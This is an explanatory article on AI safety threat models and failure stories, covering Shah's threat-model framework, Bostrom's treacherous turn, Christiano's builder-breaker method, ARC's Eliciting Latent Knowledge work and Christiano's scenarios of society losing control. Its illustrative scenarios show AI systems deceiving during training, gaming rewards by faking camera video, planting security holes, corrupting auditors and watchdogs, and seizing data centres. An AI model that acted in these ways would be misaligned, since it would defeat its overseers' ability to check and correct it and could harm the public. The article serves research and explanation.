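# Failure stories and threat models for advanced AI: how they are written, tested and used

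## What failure stories and threat models are

A failure story is a concrete sequence of events by which the development of artificial intelligence (AI) ends in catastrophe. It usually starts from something like the present day: a company trains a powerful system, the system pursues something its makers did not intend, people notice too late or fail to respond, and humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent such outcomes, write these stories partly because no such catastrophe has happened yet. They have no wreckage to examine, as accident investigators do, so they have to use written scenarios instead.

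A threat model combines a claim about how people will build powerful AI with a claim about how that kind of AI causes catastrophe. Each failure story rests on a threat model, and many stories can share the same one. Suppose the threat model is that companies train neural networks on a very wide range of tasks, and that such networks behave badly when circumstances change. In one story the change could be a pandemic, and in another a war. If the pandemic never comes, the first story is wrong, but the threat model could still be right. Both stories are wrong if powerful AI comes from a quite different technology, because the threat model they share is wrong.

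Usage in the field is looser than this. *Threat Models (AI)*, an entry by Quinn and Pfau on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, defines a threat model simply as a story of how a particular risk plays out. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda written at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, defines it more strictly as a rigorous exploration of a possible risk. The institute wanted careful work arguing against a risk as much as work arguing for it.

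### Forecasts, arguments and attackers

Unlike a forecast, a failure story need not attach a probability or a date to an outcome. *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a 2022 post by DeepMind's safety team, offers a threat model for how misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, if it did cause one. This leaves open how likely such a catastrophe is. Someone who puts that chance at 5 per cent, and attributes 60 per cent of it to the path in the threat model, gives that path a 3 per cent chance of coming true but can still regard it as the best story available.

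Rohin Shah, who heads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, reasons in roughly this way. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said that existing arguments make catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify a great deal of effort, but that none shows it would happen by default. He granted that training could easily teach a system to deceive. But he said companies will probably train on tasks that last a week or a month at most, and he would expect that to produce a system that cheats for a high score at the end of the week, which is some way short of planning to take over the world.

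An abstract argument for risk moves from general premises to a conclusion without describing any events. One such argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and people depend on resources, so a very capable system with the wrong goal endangers people. This argument doesn't mention companies or training runs, so no fact about them counts against it. That makes it harder to refute, but an engineer cannot tell from it what to change. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds that most writing on extinction from AI is abstract in this way, and that step-by-step accounts of how current systems could lead to catastrophe are scarce.

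The phrase "threat model" also has an older and narrower meaning in computer security. A security engineer specifies what an attacker might be able to do and designs defences against that attacker. For example, the attacker might know one or two unpublished software flaws, have help from an employee without administrator rights, and want customer data. Chin prefers not to use the phrase for AI, because it implies a threat actor and some AI risks have no clear one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the term "risk modelling" for a similar reason. AI safety researchers still use both senses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses "threat modelling" for working out what hostile users could do with a capable system. For misalignment, it also borrows from security and treats the AI itself as an untrusted insider.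 The analogy fails where harm comes from the interaction of many firms and systems and no single one is at fault.

### The development model and the risk model

The division of a threat model into two halves comes from a talk Shah gave in February 2021. According to the announcement, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup* (2021), researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, find it very hard to decide what to work on. Shah proposed starting with a story that leads from today's world to an AI-caused catastrophe, then judging research by how much less likely it makes that story.

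In his slides for the talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divides such a story into a *development model* of how people arrive at artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a *risk model* of how AGI leads to existential catastrophe. He uses "AGI" here to mean only a powerful AI system, and he deliberately leaves the level of power vague.

The utility maximiser is the standard agent of older writing on AI risk. It has a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome a number, and it picks the plan with the highest expected U. The risk model follows almost directly from this description. For nearly any U, a plan that includes gaining power, staying in operation and collecting resources scores higher than one that does not, and people are liable to get in the way. Possible remedies include making the system optimise only mildly, penalising it for large effects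 on the world, and having it learn the right U from human behaviour. But there is no account of how anyone would come to build such a system, and the slide presenting this example gives no estimate of how likely AGI is to fit the description.

With deep learning, the missing part was an account of what goes wrong once AGI exists. In 2021, Shah thought two routes to AGI looked plausible: deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, and language modelling, in which a network learns to predict missing words. Engineers were already working on both. But knowing how the network is developed doesn't explain what goes wrong afterwards, so the gap comes just before the question of solutions.

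His own candidate, which he called bad generalisation, has both halves. Developers train neural networks on diverse tasks, and the networks acquire general skills; large language models and AGI from reinforcement learning are both instances. Then something in the world changes, such as a pandemic. The system uses its general reasoning to adapt, and it goes on having large effects, but it no longer does what people want. He thought it debatable, though more likely than not, that AGI would come about in this way. The list of possible remedies is longer and more practical than before:

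- train on the right objective;
- inspect the network's inner workings to check that it has learned the right concept;
- search deliberately for inputs on which it generalises badly;
- choose data and network designs that favour the wanted generalisation;
- detect unfamiliar situations and fall back on a safe, simple policy.

The remedy "optimise mildly" is a clear instruction for a utility maximiser, which has a utility function U written into its program. A trained neural network has no such line of code. Its behaviour comes from billions of adjusted numbers, and an engineer who wants it to optimise mildly must first find out whether it optimises anything at all. A remedy designed without a development model may therefore not apply to the system that gets built. Without a risk model, the engineer can examine the real network but doesn't know what to look for.

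Shah added that both halves must concern the same kind of AGI, a condition that is easy to break. An author may argue that AGI is coming because language models keep improving, and that AGI is dangerous because utility maximisers seize resources. To connect the two claims, the author must also show that improvement turns language models into something like maximisers.

In 2021 he thought the field had no compelling example of either half. Researchers have since worked out much more of the development half. In 2022 DeepMind's safety team assumed that AGI would come from scaled-up versions of existing networks, tuned with human ratings, with few further fundamental innovations. By 2025 Shah and colleagues were also explaining how each assumption about development affected safety work. They find it plausible that powerful AI arrives by 2030, so they favour safeguards that developers can add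 quickly to existing training methods. They expect no large jump in ability without a comparable increase in computing power and research effort, so they count on finding flaws by testing as systems improve. If they are wrong about jumps, they have less reason to rely on testing.

### Terms for what goes wrong

Developers train a system with a signal, such as rewards or ratings, that measures how well it is doing. *Outer misalignment* means that this signal itself rewards something other than what people want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which human evaluators meant to reward correct answers, but their feedback made AI systems better at convincing them that answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

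*Specification gaming* is behaviour that exploits such a flaw to score well on the given measure in ways the designers did not want. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that praised an argument when the user claimed to like it and criticised the same argument when the user claimed to dislike it. If raters favour answers that match their own views, an assistant can score well by flattering them.

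*Inner misalignment* means that the system learns a different goal from the one its training signal rewards. The usual analogy is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception.

*Goal misgeneralisation* is competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those seen in training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, at the end of a level. When they moved the coin, the agent could still get through the level, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats this as related to inner misalignment and stresses that the reward was faultless, since the agent received it if and only if it took the coin.

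DeepMind's team classifies a failure as specification gaming, rather than goal misgeneralisation, if any feedback on the actual training data was bad, meaning that it failed to reward exactly what a competent and well-motivated AI would have done. They concede that one bad rating among a huge number therefore makes the whole failure specification gaming, even if that rating made no difference.

*Misaligned power-seeking* is when an AI system gains resources or influence in unintended ways because these help it pursue an unintended goal. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that writes software and earns reward for every change that goes into the product. It learns the goal of getting changes deployed rather than writing good code. Once the developers trust it with more permissions, it slips in a change with a security hole that it can later use to deploy code without oversight. The hole is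 useful to the system only because it helps get more changes deployed.

*Deceptive alignment* is behaving well in training in order to be free to pursue another goal later. The coding system would be deceptively aligned if it had written careful code in its early months because doing so would win it those permissions. Shah and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the system must also knowingly disempower people for the sake of a long-term goal. This risk concerns them most, but they cannot say how likely it is because they do not know whether training produces unwanted long-term goals. Their estimates of how likely training is to do so range from very unlikely to plausible.

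*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which might take a weekend or ten years. Progress can be fast by the calendar or fast relative to the computing power and effort that go into it. If AI systems do the research, progress may be fast by the calendar but still gradual relative to those inputs. Shah and colleagues' assumption about jumps applies only to progress relative to inputs, so it doesn't limit calendar speed.

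*The Polarity Problem* calls an outcome *unipolar* if a single superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, shapes the future, and *multipolar* if several do so through cooperation or conflict. The terms also apply to AI projects. For example, a world is unipolar if one laboratory is years ahead of the rest, and multipolar if a dozen are within months of each other. A *warning shot* is a harmful but survivable AI incident that could prompt a response. A small one would be a trading program getting caught embezzling its owner's money.

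### Four jobs for a story

People may use a failure story to predict what will happen, explain a mechanism, test a proposal for making AI safe, or persuade somebody that the danger is real.

Each added detail makes a prediction less likely to come true. If a story has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance given the steps before it, all five come true about one time in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), and a story with names and dates has far more than five steps. But detail mostly helps when explaining a mechanism, because it lets readers check whether each event would cause the next, even if a date is wrong. DeepMind's team wanted detail where it was useful but worried that too much would distract readers and raise the chance of error.

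A failure story can test a proposal without being probable or vivid. If someone claims that a training method is safe, one coherent account of how it could produce a dangerous system is enough to refute the claim, even if that outcome is unlikely. But the account has to address that particular method, and outsiders may get little from it.

Persuasion favors the opposite kind of story. The magazine article *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, retells a parable from a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. In the parable, a superintelligent AI releases a contagious and seemingly mild virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers, and people then turn to the AI for cures. The story has almost no value as a forecast, and the article presents it as one possible scenario. It cannot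 test a training method either, because it takes place long after training has ended. It can, however, give a picture to readers who do not see how software could hurt anyone. The risk is that they remember the virus and conclude that better virology would solve the problem.

*What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, a note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses concrete scenarios more modestly, to correct false assumptions such as the belief that governments would have time to respond after a superintelligence was in use. How people judge a story therefore depends on what they want to use it for. *Threat Model Literature Review*, the companion to DeepMind's post, rates published threat models by how well they help researchers find and rank projects, and warns readers not to take the ratings as judgements of the work as a whole.

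### The sudden takeover in *Superintelligence*

Much of the later writing responds to one scenario, the sudden takeover by a single AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). Scientists build a "seed" AI that can improve its own design. At some point it becomes better at AI research than its programmers, each improvement speeds up the next, and its abilities grow rapidly. It then hides its progress, acts docile, escapes confinement by hacking or by persuading its keepers to release it, and secretly raises money for more computers. When it no longer needs secrecy, it attacks, perhaps with a weapon it has invented, or it builds over the habitat people live in. Takeoff is fast, the outcome is unipolar, and the secrecy makes a warning shot unlikely. Bostrom cautioned readers against fixating on the details, which he thought unknowable and offered only as illustration.

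The scenario also takes the AI's motive as given. The argument for that motive comes from other chapters, and John Danaher reconstructs it on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). Its premises are that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that many final goals give a system reason to acquire resources without limit. The conclusion is that the first superintelligence could have both the power and the reason to do things that cause human extinction, since human bodies consist of useful resources and human lives depend on many more.

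Bostrom argues that developers can't rely on testing to catch an unfriendly AI, because it has reason to behave well under test until it is too strong for anyone to stop. He calls this scenario the "treacherous turn". Danaher finds the argument superficially plausible but thinks it has serious implications. If a dangerous AI would also pass the tests, no amount of evidence can rule out the danger, and a dangerous AI may already exist.

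In Shah's terms, the takeover scenario has a detailed risk model but only a sketch of a development model, because it hardly describes the research that produces the seed AI. Within a few years, several companies were training ever larger neural networks and putting them to commercial use, and writers who took the danger seriously wanted stories that began from that situation. In Paul Christiano's 2019 stories, for instance, people lose control when AI is already in use throughout the economy.

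## Testing a training method by telling how it could fail

Paul Christiano also uses failure stories to test methods of training AI. In a 2021 essay on how he does research, he described alternating between thinking of a method that might produce an aligned AI and looking for a plausible story in which that method produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He calls this outcome "egregious misalignment". Christiano wants a method that works in the worst case, whatever neural networks turn out to learn, so his stories only have to be possible, whereas Shah's way of ranking research needs a story that might well come true.

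He also rejects a method if it is uncompetitive, meaning that AI trained with it costs much more or does much less than AI trained without it. Without this condition the problem would be trivial, because a method could prevent deception by producing an AI that does nothing.

Christiano starts from an ordinary training method with no special safeguards. If he has no failure story for some class of methods, he tries to tell one that covers the whole class. If he can't, he specifies the method in more detail, which makes a failure easier to find. Once he has a story, he adds detail and discards the story if it contradicts itself or something he knows about the world. If the story holds up, he repairs the method or looks for another method. When every method looks doomed and he has no new ideas, he may add an explicit assumption that rules out some of the stories. For example, his "strategy-stealing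 assumption" is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategy an unaligned AI would use to gain influence.

He would count either of two outcomes as a victory. In one, researchers have a precise method and nobody can tell a plausible story of how it fails, even after years of trying. In the other, the stories about particular methods lead to a general story of why alignment is impossible, or at least to a simple situation in which misalignment looks inevitable. He put the chance of finding a method that nobody can break at 25–50 per cent.

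One reader of the essay recognised its approach as counterexample-guided synthesis, a technique from programming research. The goal is to show that there is a single training method that is safe in every plausible world. Nobody can check every method against every world, so the researcher keeps a short list of worlds where earlier methods failed, finds a method that is safe in all of them, looks for a new world where that method fails, and adds it to the list. In programming, a computer can often check whether a counterexample is valid, but here a person has to judge whether the world is plausible.

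### Three methods and their failure stories

Christiano's first example uses human feedback. An AI sees the world through cameras and acts through motors. Its developers train a network to predict what the cameras will show after a sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and another network learns to predict their ratings. When the AI is in use, it searches for plans whose predicted videos would get high ratings.

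Suppose the predicting network models the world better than the raters do. Some plans then gain influence in ways that the network can predict but no human can see. Enough influence makes it possible to hack the cameras, and faked video can look far better than any future that could really happen. The search therefore picks a plan that covertly gathers resources and uses them to fake the video.

To check this story, Christiano suggested some possible details. The AI might be designing a new computing cluster. It changes some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody recognises, and it sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. It ends up corrupting the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. He saw nothing in this that contradicted what he knew. He thought this kind of cheating was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain, and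 that was enough for him to keep looking for a better method.

A natural fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences the raters would miss. Iterated amplification and debate are proposals of this kind. Roughly, they break a judgement that is too hard for a person into smaller questions that a person can check.

In Christiano's story against this whole family, training the predicting network meant searching through a huge number of possible models of physics and keeping one that predicts video well. That model also predicts events off camera, such as what code is running on a computer, and these predictions are valuable and have no close substitute. But the search took far more computation than the trained AI can do when it answers a question, and it produced too many intermediate results to store in the network, so the assistants cannot retrace it in small steps and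 explain to a person why the model is right. Developers who refuse to use the model are no longer competitive. If they use it, the AI may again find a plan that hacks the cameras, this time through computers outside anyone's view, and the assistants cannot tell them about it.

The third method, imitative generalisation, restricts the search to models of the world that a person can understand, perhaps with help. In simplified form, it looks for the description *z* with the highest value of

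log P(*z*) + log P(*D* | *z*)

P(*z*) is how plausible the description *z* looks to a person who hasn't seen the data *D*, and P(*D* | *z*) is how well a person who believes *z* can predict *D*. If the method works, someone who understands the winning description can both predict the next frame of video and notice that the camera has been hacked.

In the failure story, the best description is written in terms of atoms and includes a simple rule for reading the video off them. Adding an explanation of which atoms make up a person or a camera would lower P(*z*), because the added claims might be wrong. It would not change P(*D* | *z*), because the video can already be predicted without it. The search therefore leaves the explanation out, and people get an excellent description of the atoms but cannot tell which ones make up the camera.

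This story turned out to be inconsistent. The computer running the AI is part of the world the AI has to predict, and no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains itself. Christiano called this discovery "a temporary sigh of relief". The AI must use shortcuts for some parts of the world, but these need not match human concepts. They could work at a lower level than people are used to, or be alien. The chapter that translates them into human terms would still lower the score without improving any prediction. Christiano thought this version of the story could probably happen, so he went back to improving or replacing the method.

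### What counts as plausible

Christiano treats a failure story as plausible until he can show that it isn't, and he doesn't ask how probable it is. Stories tend to get stranger as they get more concrete, and he accepts this until a story contradicts some clear assumption about reality. He then tries to state that assumption and explain why failing in a story that violates it doesn't count against the training method.

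People who study algorithms also design for the worst case, but their worst case is something like a particular graph (a set of points joined by lines) on which the algorithm runs slowly. They can list every point and line in it, whereas no one can list everything in a story about the world. Christiano concedes that this gives theorists firmer intuitions about what counts as a hard case, but he thinks the difference is usually one of degree. Theorists also start with something vague, such as two dense clusters with a couple of lines between them, and they rarely need to write out the whole graph. He compares his approach to early cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at formal definitions. One reader said the same comparison made them more pessimistic about alignment. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe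 hypothetical attacks on practical systems easily, and that he might become more pessimistic if he went through cases where careful analysis had failed in subtle ways.

Buck Shlegeris (2021) points out in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that researchers assume the worst for several different reasons. A cryptographer assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message because a system that is private even then will also be private in easier conditions. Christiano's reason is similar, so if someone calls his story far-fetched, he can agree and still want a method that handles it.

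Another reason to assume the worst is that a misaligned AI trying to get past its overseers would be an intelligent adversary looking for weak points, so closing only some of its routes achieves little. But the training process that produces the AI is not an adversary. Shlegeris argues that if dangerous systems are rare among those training could find, it matters how rare they are. Even a method that yields a dangerous system only once in a thousand runs fails Christiano's test. A story that survives his scrutiny shows that a method can fail, but a developer deciding whether to use the method also needs to know how often it fails.

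### Objections to the method

Many people doubt the stories because no real network will learn to simulate physics atom by atom or derive its conclusions from a neat list of axioms. Christiano agrees that none will, but he expects powerful systems to do some things that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling, along with much else. He doubts that a safety method that fails on simple thinking will work on complicated thinking, and he knows of no proposal that works *because* a network is messy. A bigger, messier network is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable throughout. He admits that a method could handle simple thinking and still fail on complex thinking, in which case he would start with the simple cases and move on.

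Others suspect that he has set himself an impossible task, since any method must fail under some conditions. His reply rests mostly on intuition, as he says. In theoretical computer science and mathematics, researchers surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't, and he thinks worst-case alignment is more like those problems than messy, practical alignment is. He also feels that if a program he wrote is searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he has made an avoidable mistake. Another commenter found this misleading, because nobody can yet write down a training method that avoids the mistake. Both can be right, since a failure may be avoidable in principle even if every known method produces it. But an intuition that the problem ought to be soluble is weak evidence for a figure as high as 50 per cent.

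Shah's basic worry about any training method is that developers can't fully control what patterns of thought a network learns or how these will behave in new circumstances. It seemed to him that he could raise it against every method, in which case the search for a new one would never end.

Christiano answered that this was not yet the kind of story he wanted, because a story has to end with "and then something bad happens". He would start with the trivial version, in which the algorithm doesn't work and people die, and ask what the network had learned. For the story to hold, the network must behave well on the training data and still kill people in a new situation. He would then try to refute the story by showing that some other network does better in training or is easier to learn. If he couldn't, he would add more detail to the story.

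Shah then offered a template much like his bad-generalisation threat model: the model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance its developers considered, and then one they neglected arises. He usually couldn't fill in the particulars, since the developers could presumably think of anything he could, but the template seemed to meet Christiano's standard of plausibility. Christiano said that he started roughly there and would then ask what about the rule and the circumstance led the model to kill people. He can ask for more detail in any direction, but only so many times before he has to admit that the story seems plausible enough.

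Christiano and Shah ended without much disagreement. Christiano accepted that this way of testing takes discretion, and Shah said he could not reproduce that discretion himself. This is a weakness, because two careful people could examine the same training method and disagree about whether a story showed it could fail, and no formal rule would settle their disagreement.

Finally, some researchers think that experiments matter more than stories. Christiano largely agrees. He expected practical work to outweigh theory by orders of magnitude even if theorists found a very good method, and he thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insight was coming. Only experiments can measure how much extra an aligned system costs, for instance, and they may reveal problems that nobody imagined. He argues for starting on paper because it is faster, since he can reject a method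 in the time it takes to think of one story of how it fails.

### *Eliciting latent knowledge*

The best-known product of this approach is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), released in December 2021 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano had founded that year. It turned the approach into a game between a "builder", who proposes training methods, and a "breaker", who tells stories in which those methods fail. It applied the game to a single problem, how to get an AI to report what it knows.

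In their example an AI runs the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. As in the human feedback story, a network predicts what a camera will show, and the AI searches for actions that lead to good-looking video. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. A network that correctly predicts the faked video must in some sense know about the tampering. The developers therefore add a "reporter", a component that reads the network's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. A round of the game goes like this:

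1. The builder proposes to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hopes that it will also answer honestly in hard ones.
2. The breaker proposes a test case. The predicting network and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities, but the two nets contain different variables.
3. The builder describes the reporter they want, a "direct translator" that converts the network's variables into the human's.
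4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. This "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.
5. The builder can ask for more detail and try to show that the breaker's case is implausible.

Both reporters give the same answers on the easy cases, so it is unclear why training would favor the honest one. The builder must either refute this counterexample or propose a new method, and if they refute it, the breaker has to find another.

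Christiano and colleagues restrict the breaker to clear failures. The AI must understand the question, give a plainly wrong answer, and know that the answer is wrong. This lets the players put off the question of what it means for a network to "know" something.

In a later round the builder penalises complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning and the direct translator ought to be simpler. The breaker responds by making the predicting network larger. The translator may have to grow with it, but the human simulator stays the same size because it depends only on how the human thinks. Eventually the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two, so the penalty favours the dishonest reporter.

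Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that the problem has a worst-case solution, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample that ARC had already listed, which is much easier than solving the problem.

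One prize-winning idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. For example, in a series of thefts, the robber might put a screen showing a fake video in front of the camera, a little faster each time. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, so no viewer can notice it. The human simulator then switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe", while the direct translator's answer stays the same. ARC replied that the network might represent the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" changes a sentence slightly but reverses its meaning, so the direct translator's answers would jump as well.

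The contest is some evidence that other people can learn the method, though Shah doubted his own ability to use it. Many entrants independently came up with ideas that ARC had already considered. But ARC's staff decided which counterexamples counted, and they acknowledged making many fuzzy judgement calls.

### From stories to estimates

By 2023 ARC had moved on to mechanistic anomaly detection. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu of ARC explained that researchers would look for unusual events inside a network, hoping that these would warn of a treacherous turn. ARC has since mostly set this work aside. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer writes that he cannot begin to explain how it would work, and he doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

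ARC now focuses on estimating how a network behaves from its inner workings rather than from samples of its behaviour. Someone who judges a network safe because it passed a thousand tests is assuming that it will behave similarly on untested inputs, and a deceptively aligned system would break that assumption. ARC therefore wants to estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour from the network's structure, even if no test has produced an example, and then train the network to make that chance small.

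The central conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is that for any network design and any level of precision, some method of calculating from the network's structure does at least as well as random sampling, on average over random networks of that design. Winer reports that for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, ARC's algorithm uses the weights to estimate the network's average output on random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. But this result is an average over networks with random weights, and trained networks are far from random. ARC hopes to deal with trained networks by identifying the structure that training adds, but Winer says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

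ARC still uses worst-case stories to shape this plan. Cryptographers think it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, no analysis of the finished network could help. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who returned to lead ARC that year, estimates a 20–30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. By this he means that developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. He sees ARC's approach as the best single backup. It depends on every computational phenomenon having a good explanation, which he thinks very likely, and on it being practical to find such explanations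 for neural networks, to which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

He has also moved closer to the people who said that experiments matter more. He now thinks the large majority of alignment work should go towards scientific understanding, and a little towards fundamentally new methods. But he wouldn't count on learning how to fix the methods by watching them fail. He sees no conceptually new step between a model that seeks reward by hacking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one that would attempt to overthrow the US government.

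In the discussion below the post, Christiano says he would still check any algorithm against an AI that games its training, and against one that does well in training only to seize power later. ARC still has to define the diamond as the real thing that causes what the camera shows, so that an AI can't satisfy the definition with a convincing picture. Christiano has some ideas about why this should be possible, but calls them "far from a complete story". If ARC's bet fails, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

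## Telling how society loses control: Paul Christiano's stories

Besides the stories he uses to test training methods, Christiano has told stories about what happens to a whole society that depends on AI. He meant these to be fairly realistic and not merely possible, so readers can reasonably ask whether each step would happen.

The earliest of Christiano's stories is *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay. He thought a real catastrophe would probably not match the stereotype, in which one malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everybody. He described a slow catastrophe in part I and a sudden one in part II. In both parts, companies and governments use AI widely before people lose control, and nobody has found a way to make AI systems try to do what their operators want.

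### Part I: goals that are easy to measure

A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder to do by trial and error, because nobody can quickly tell whether the help was any good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well.

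Goals that are easy to measure already have an advantage, and machine learning increases it by letting developers search an enormous number of strategies for the one that scores best. People try to use this search by choosing proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as profit for a company. At first, higher profit goes with better service to customers, but eventually it comes mostly from manipulating them, capturing regulators and stealing. A police force that aims for fewer complaints ends up hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain. Investors who want to do good with their profits are surrounded by advisers skilled at convincing them that they have done good.

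For a while people notice these problems and fix them with better proxies and new rules. As the economy becomes more complicated, the problems get too hard for humans to fix by reasoning, so people hand the work to machines, which again optimise something measurable. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. By the end, human values are only one fairly weak influence on the future among others. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

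The story assumes that machine learning stays much better at pursuing measurable goals than other goals, and that anyone who holds back loses out to competitors. It doesn't require an AI with a secret plan. Its weakest point is the claim that people eventually lose the ability to correct the proxies. Christiano argues that the world becomes too complex for people to reason about, and that the machines they use to help also have measurable goals. This explains why correcting the proxies gets harder, but it doesn't show that people permanently lose the ability to do it.

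The story is also difficult to test, because a society in no danger could look much like the one it describes. In the story, people really get richer for a while, many vaguely feel that something is wrong, and intellectuals disagree about whether it is. Christiano grants that people could reasonably doubt whether the AI systems' purposes were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

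### Part II: systems that seek influence

Training searches through a huge number of policies, or ways of deciding what to do, and developers keep the ones that score well. Once some policies include a detailed understanding of the world, a policy that seeks influence for itself will also score well, since doing well in training is a good way to get influence. Christiano said he didn't know how often training would find such a policy.

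Influence is useful for many goals, and only a small share of possible goals match what developers intend, so systems that seek influence may be common. But training gradually modifies policies that already succeed, so a system might be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano found this only partly reassuring. If the system still understood its goal imperfectly, seeking slightly more influence could raise its score as much as understanding the goal better. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

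At first these systems earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice. If people give more power to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain power. The AI systems people need to police them are trained in the same kind of way. Occasionally a system fails visibly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People understand the danger in general, but they can't tell how large it is and precautions are expensive, so they may wait for a clear warning shot. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning.

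Eventually society relies so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. An influence-seeking system may then gain more by securing power for the aftermath of a collapse than by cooperating. The likely trigger is a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems misbehave, the disturbance pushes others into situations unlike their training, and frightened people make things worse. Ordinary disasters can unfold the same way, but this one leaves the survivors with capable systems that they cannot get rid of. People could also lose control quietly, with military leaders giving an order one day and finding that the automated forces ignore it.

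Besides the unknown frequency of influence-seekers, the weak point in Christiano's story is that many separate systems must turn on people at about the same time. In 2019 he explained this by saying that one shock would change the incentives of all of them. But a system that acted alone would lose, and he didn't explain how each one would know that the others were about to act.

### The 2021 story

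*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) has a single continuous plot and no influence-seekers. The failure is outer misalignment, because every AI in the story does what its training rewarded, which is to bring about results that people will judge good in hindsight.

The story begins with an economic boom in which AI runs factories, warehouses and building sites, designs the robots that work there, and decides which companies to invest in. Robots build data centres with money from automated funds. The American defence establishment no longer knows what a war would look like, but its top priority is for the boom to move as fast in the United States as in China.

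Soon people can't explain why one robot design is better than another, so they judge by results. Amazon pays its shareholders, the products sell, and the cities survive in war games. Some of the results turn out to be fake. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city, then corrupt the communications so that everything there still looks fine.

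These problems are easy to fix. Developers penalize the systems heavily whenever a fraud comes to light later, and add satellites, more cameras and audits of the auditors. The systems learn to make sure nothing will look suspicious next year either. When drones can steal and kidnap without being traced to their owners, regulators find a way to trace them, and the attacks stop. People can see that the rules work, though hardly anyone understands how.

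Meanwhile the automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Academics study AI-designed machines much as biologists study organisms, and chief executives sound well informed because AI assistants write their talking points. Many people are frightened. They could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and AI forecasts show this convincingly. Besides, people have beautiful new homes and are healthier and happier by every measure they have.

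At first, watchdog systems explain why a particular development is dangerous, and people act on the warnings. Later, nobody can tell real warnings from bogus ones. A watchdog can always produce a frightening story if its training rewards frightening stories. Some auditors always report that all is well, while more sceptical ones always report a problem they can't demonstrate, and people grow numb to the warnings. Investigators who take a factory apart find robots and components they don't recognise, and they can't tell whether the factory makes widgets or weapons.

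By now the whole system is optimised to prevent reports of trouble, and one way to do that is to control whatever produces the reports. The same thing happens in the SmartVault's faked video, but here it happens across a civilisation. Machines put security holes into some sensors and destroy others too fast for anyone to notice. They seize the data centres, replace the training data with endless good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

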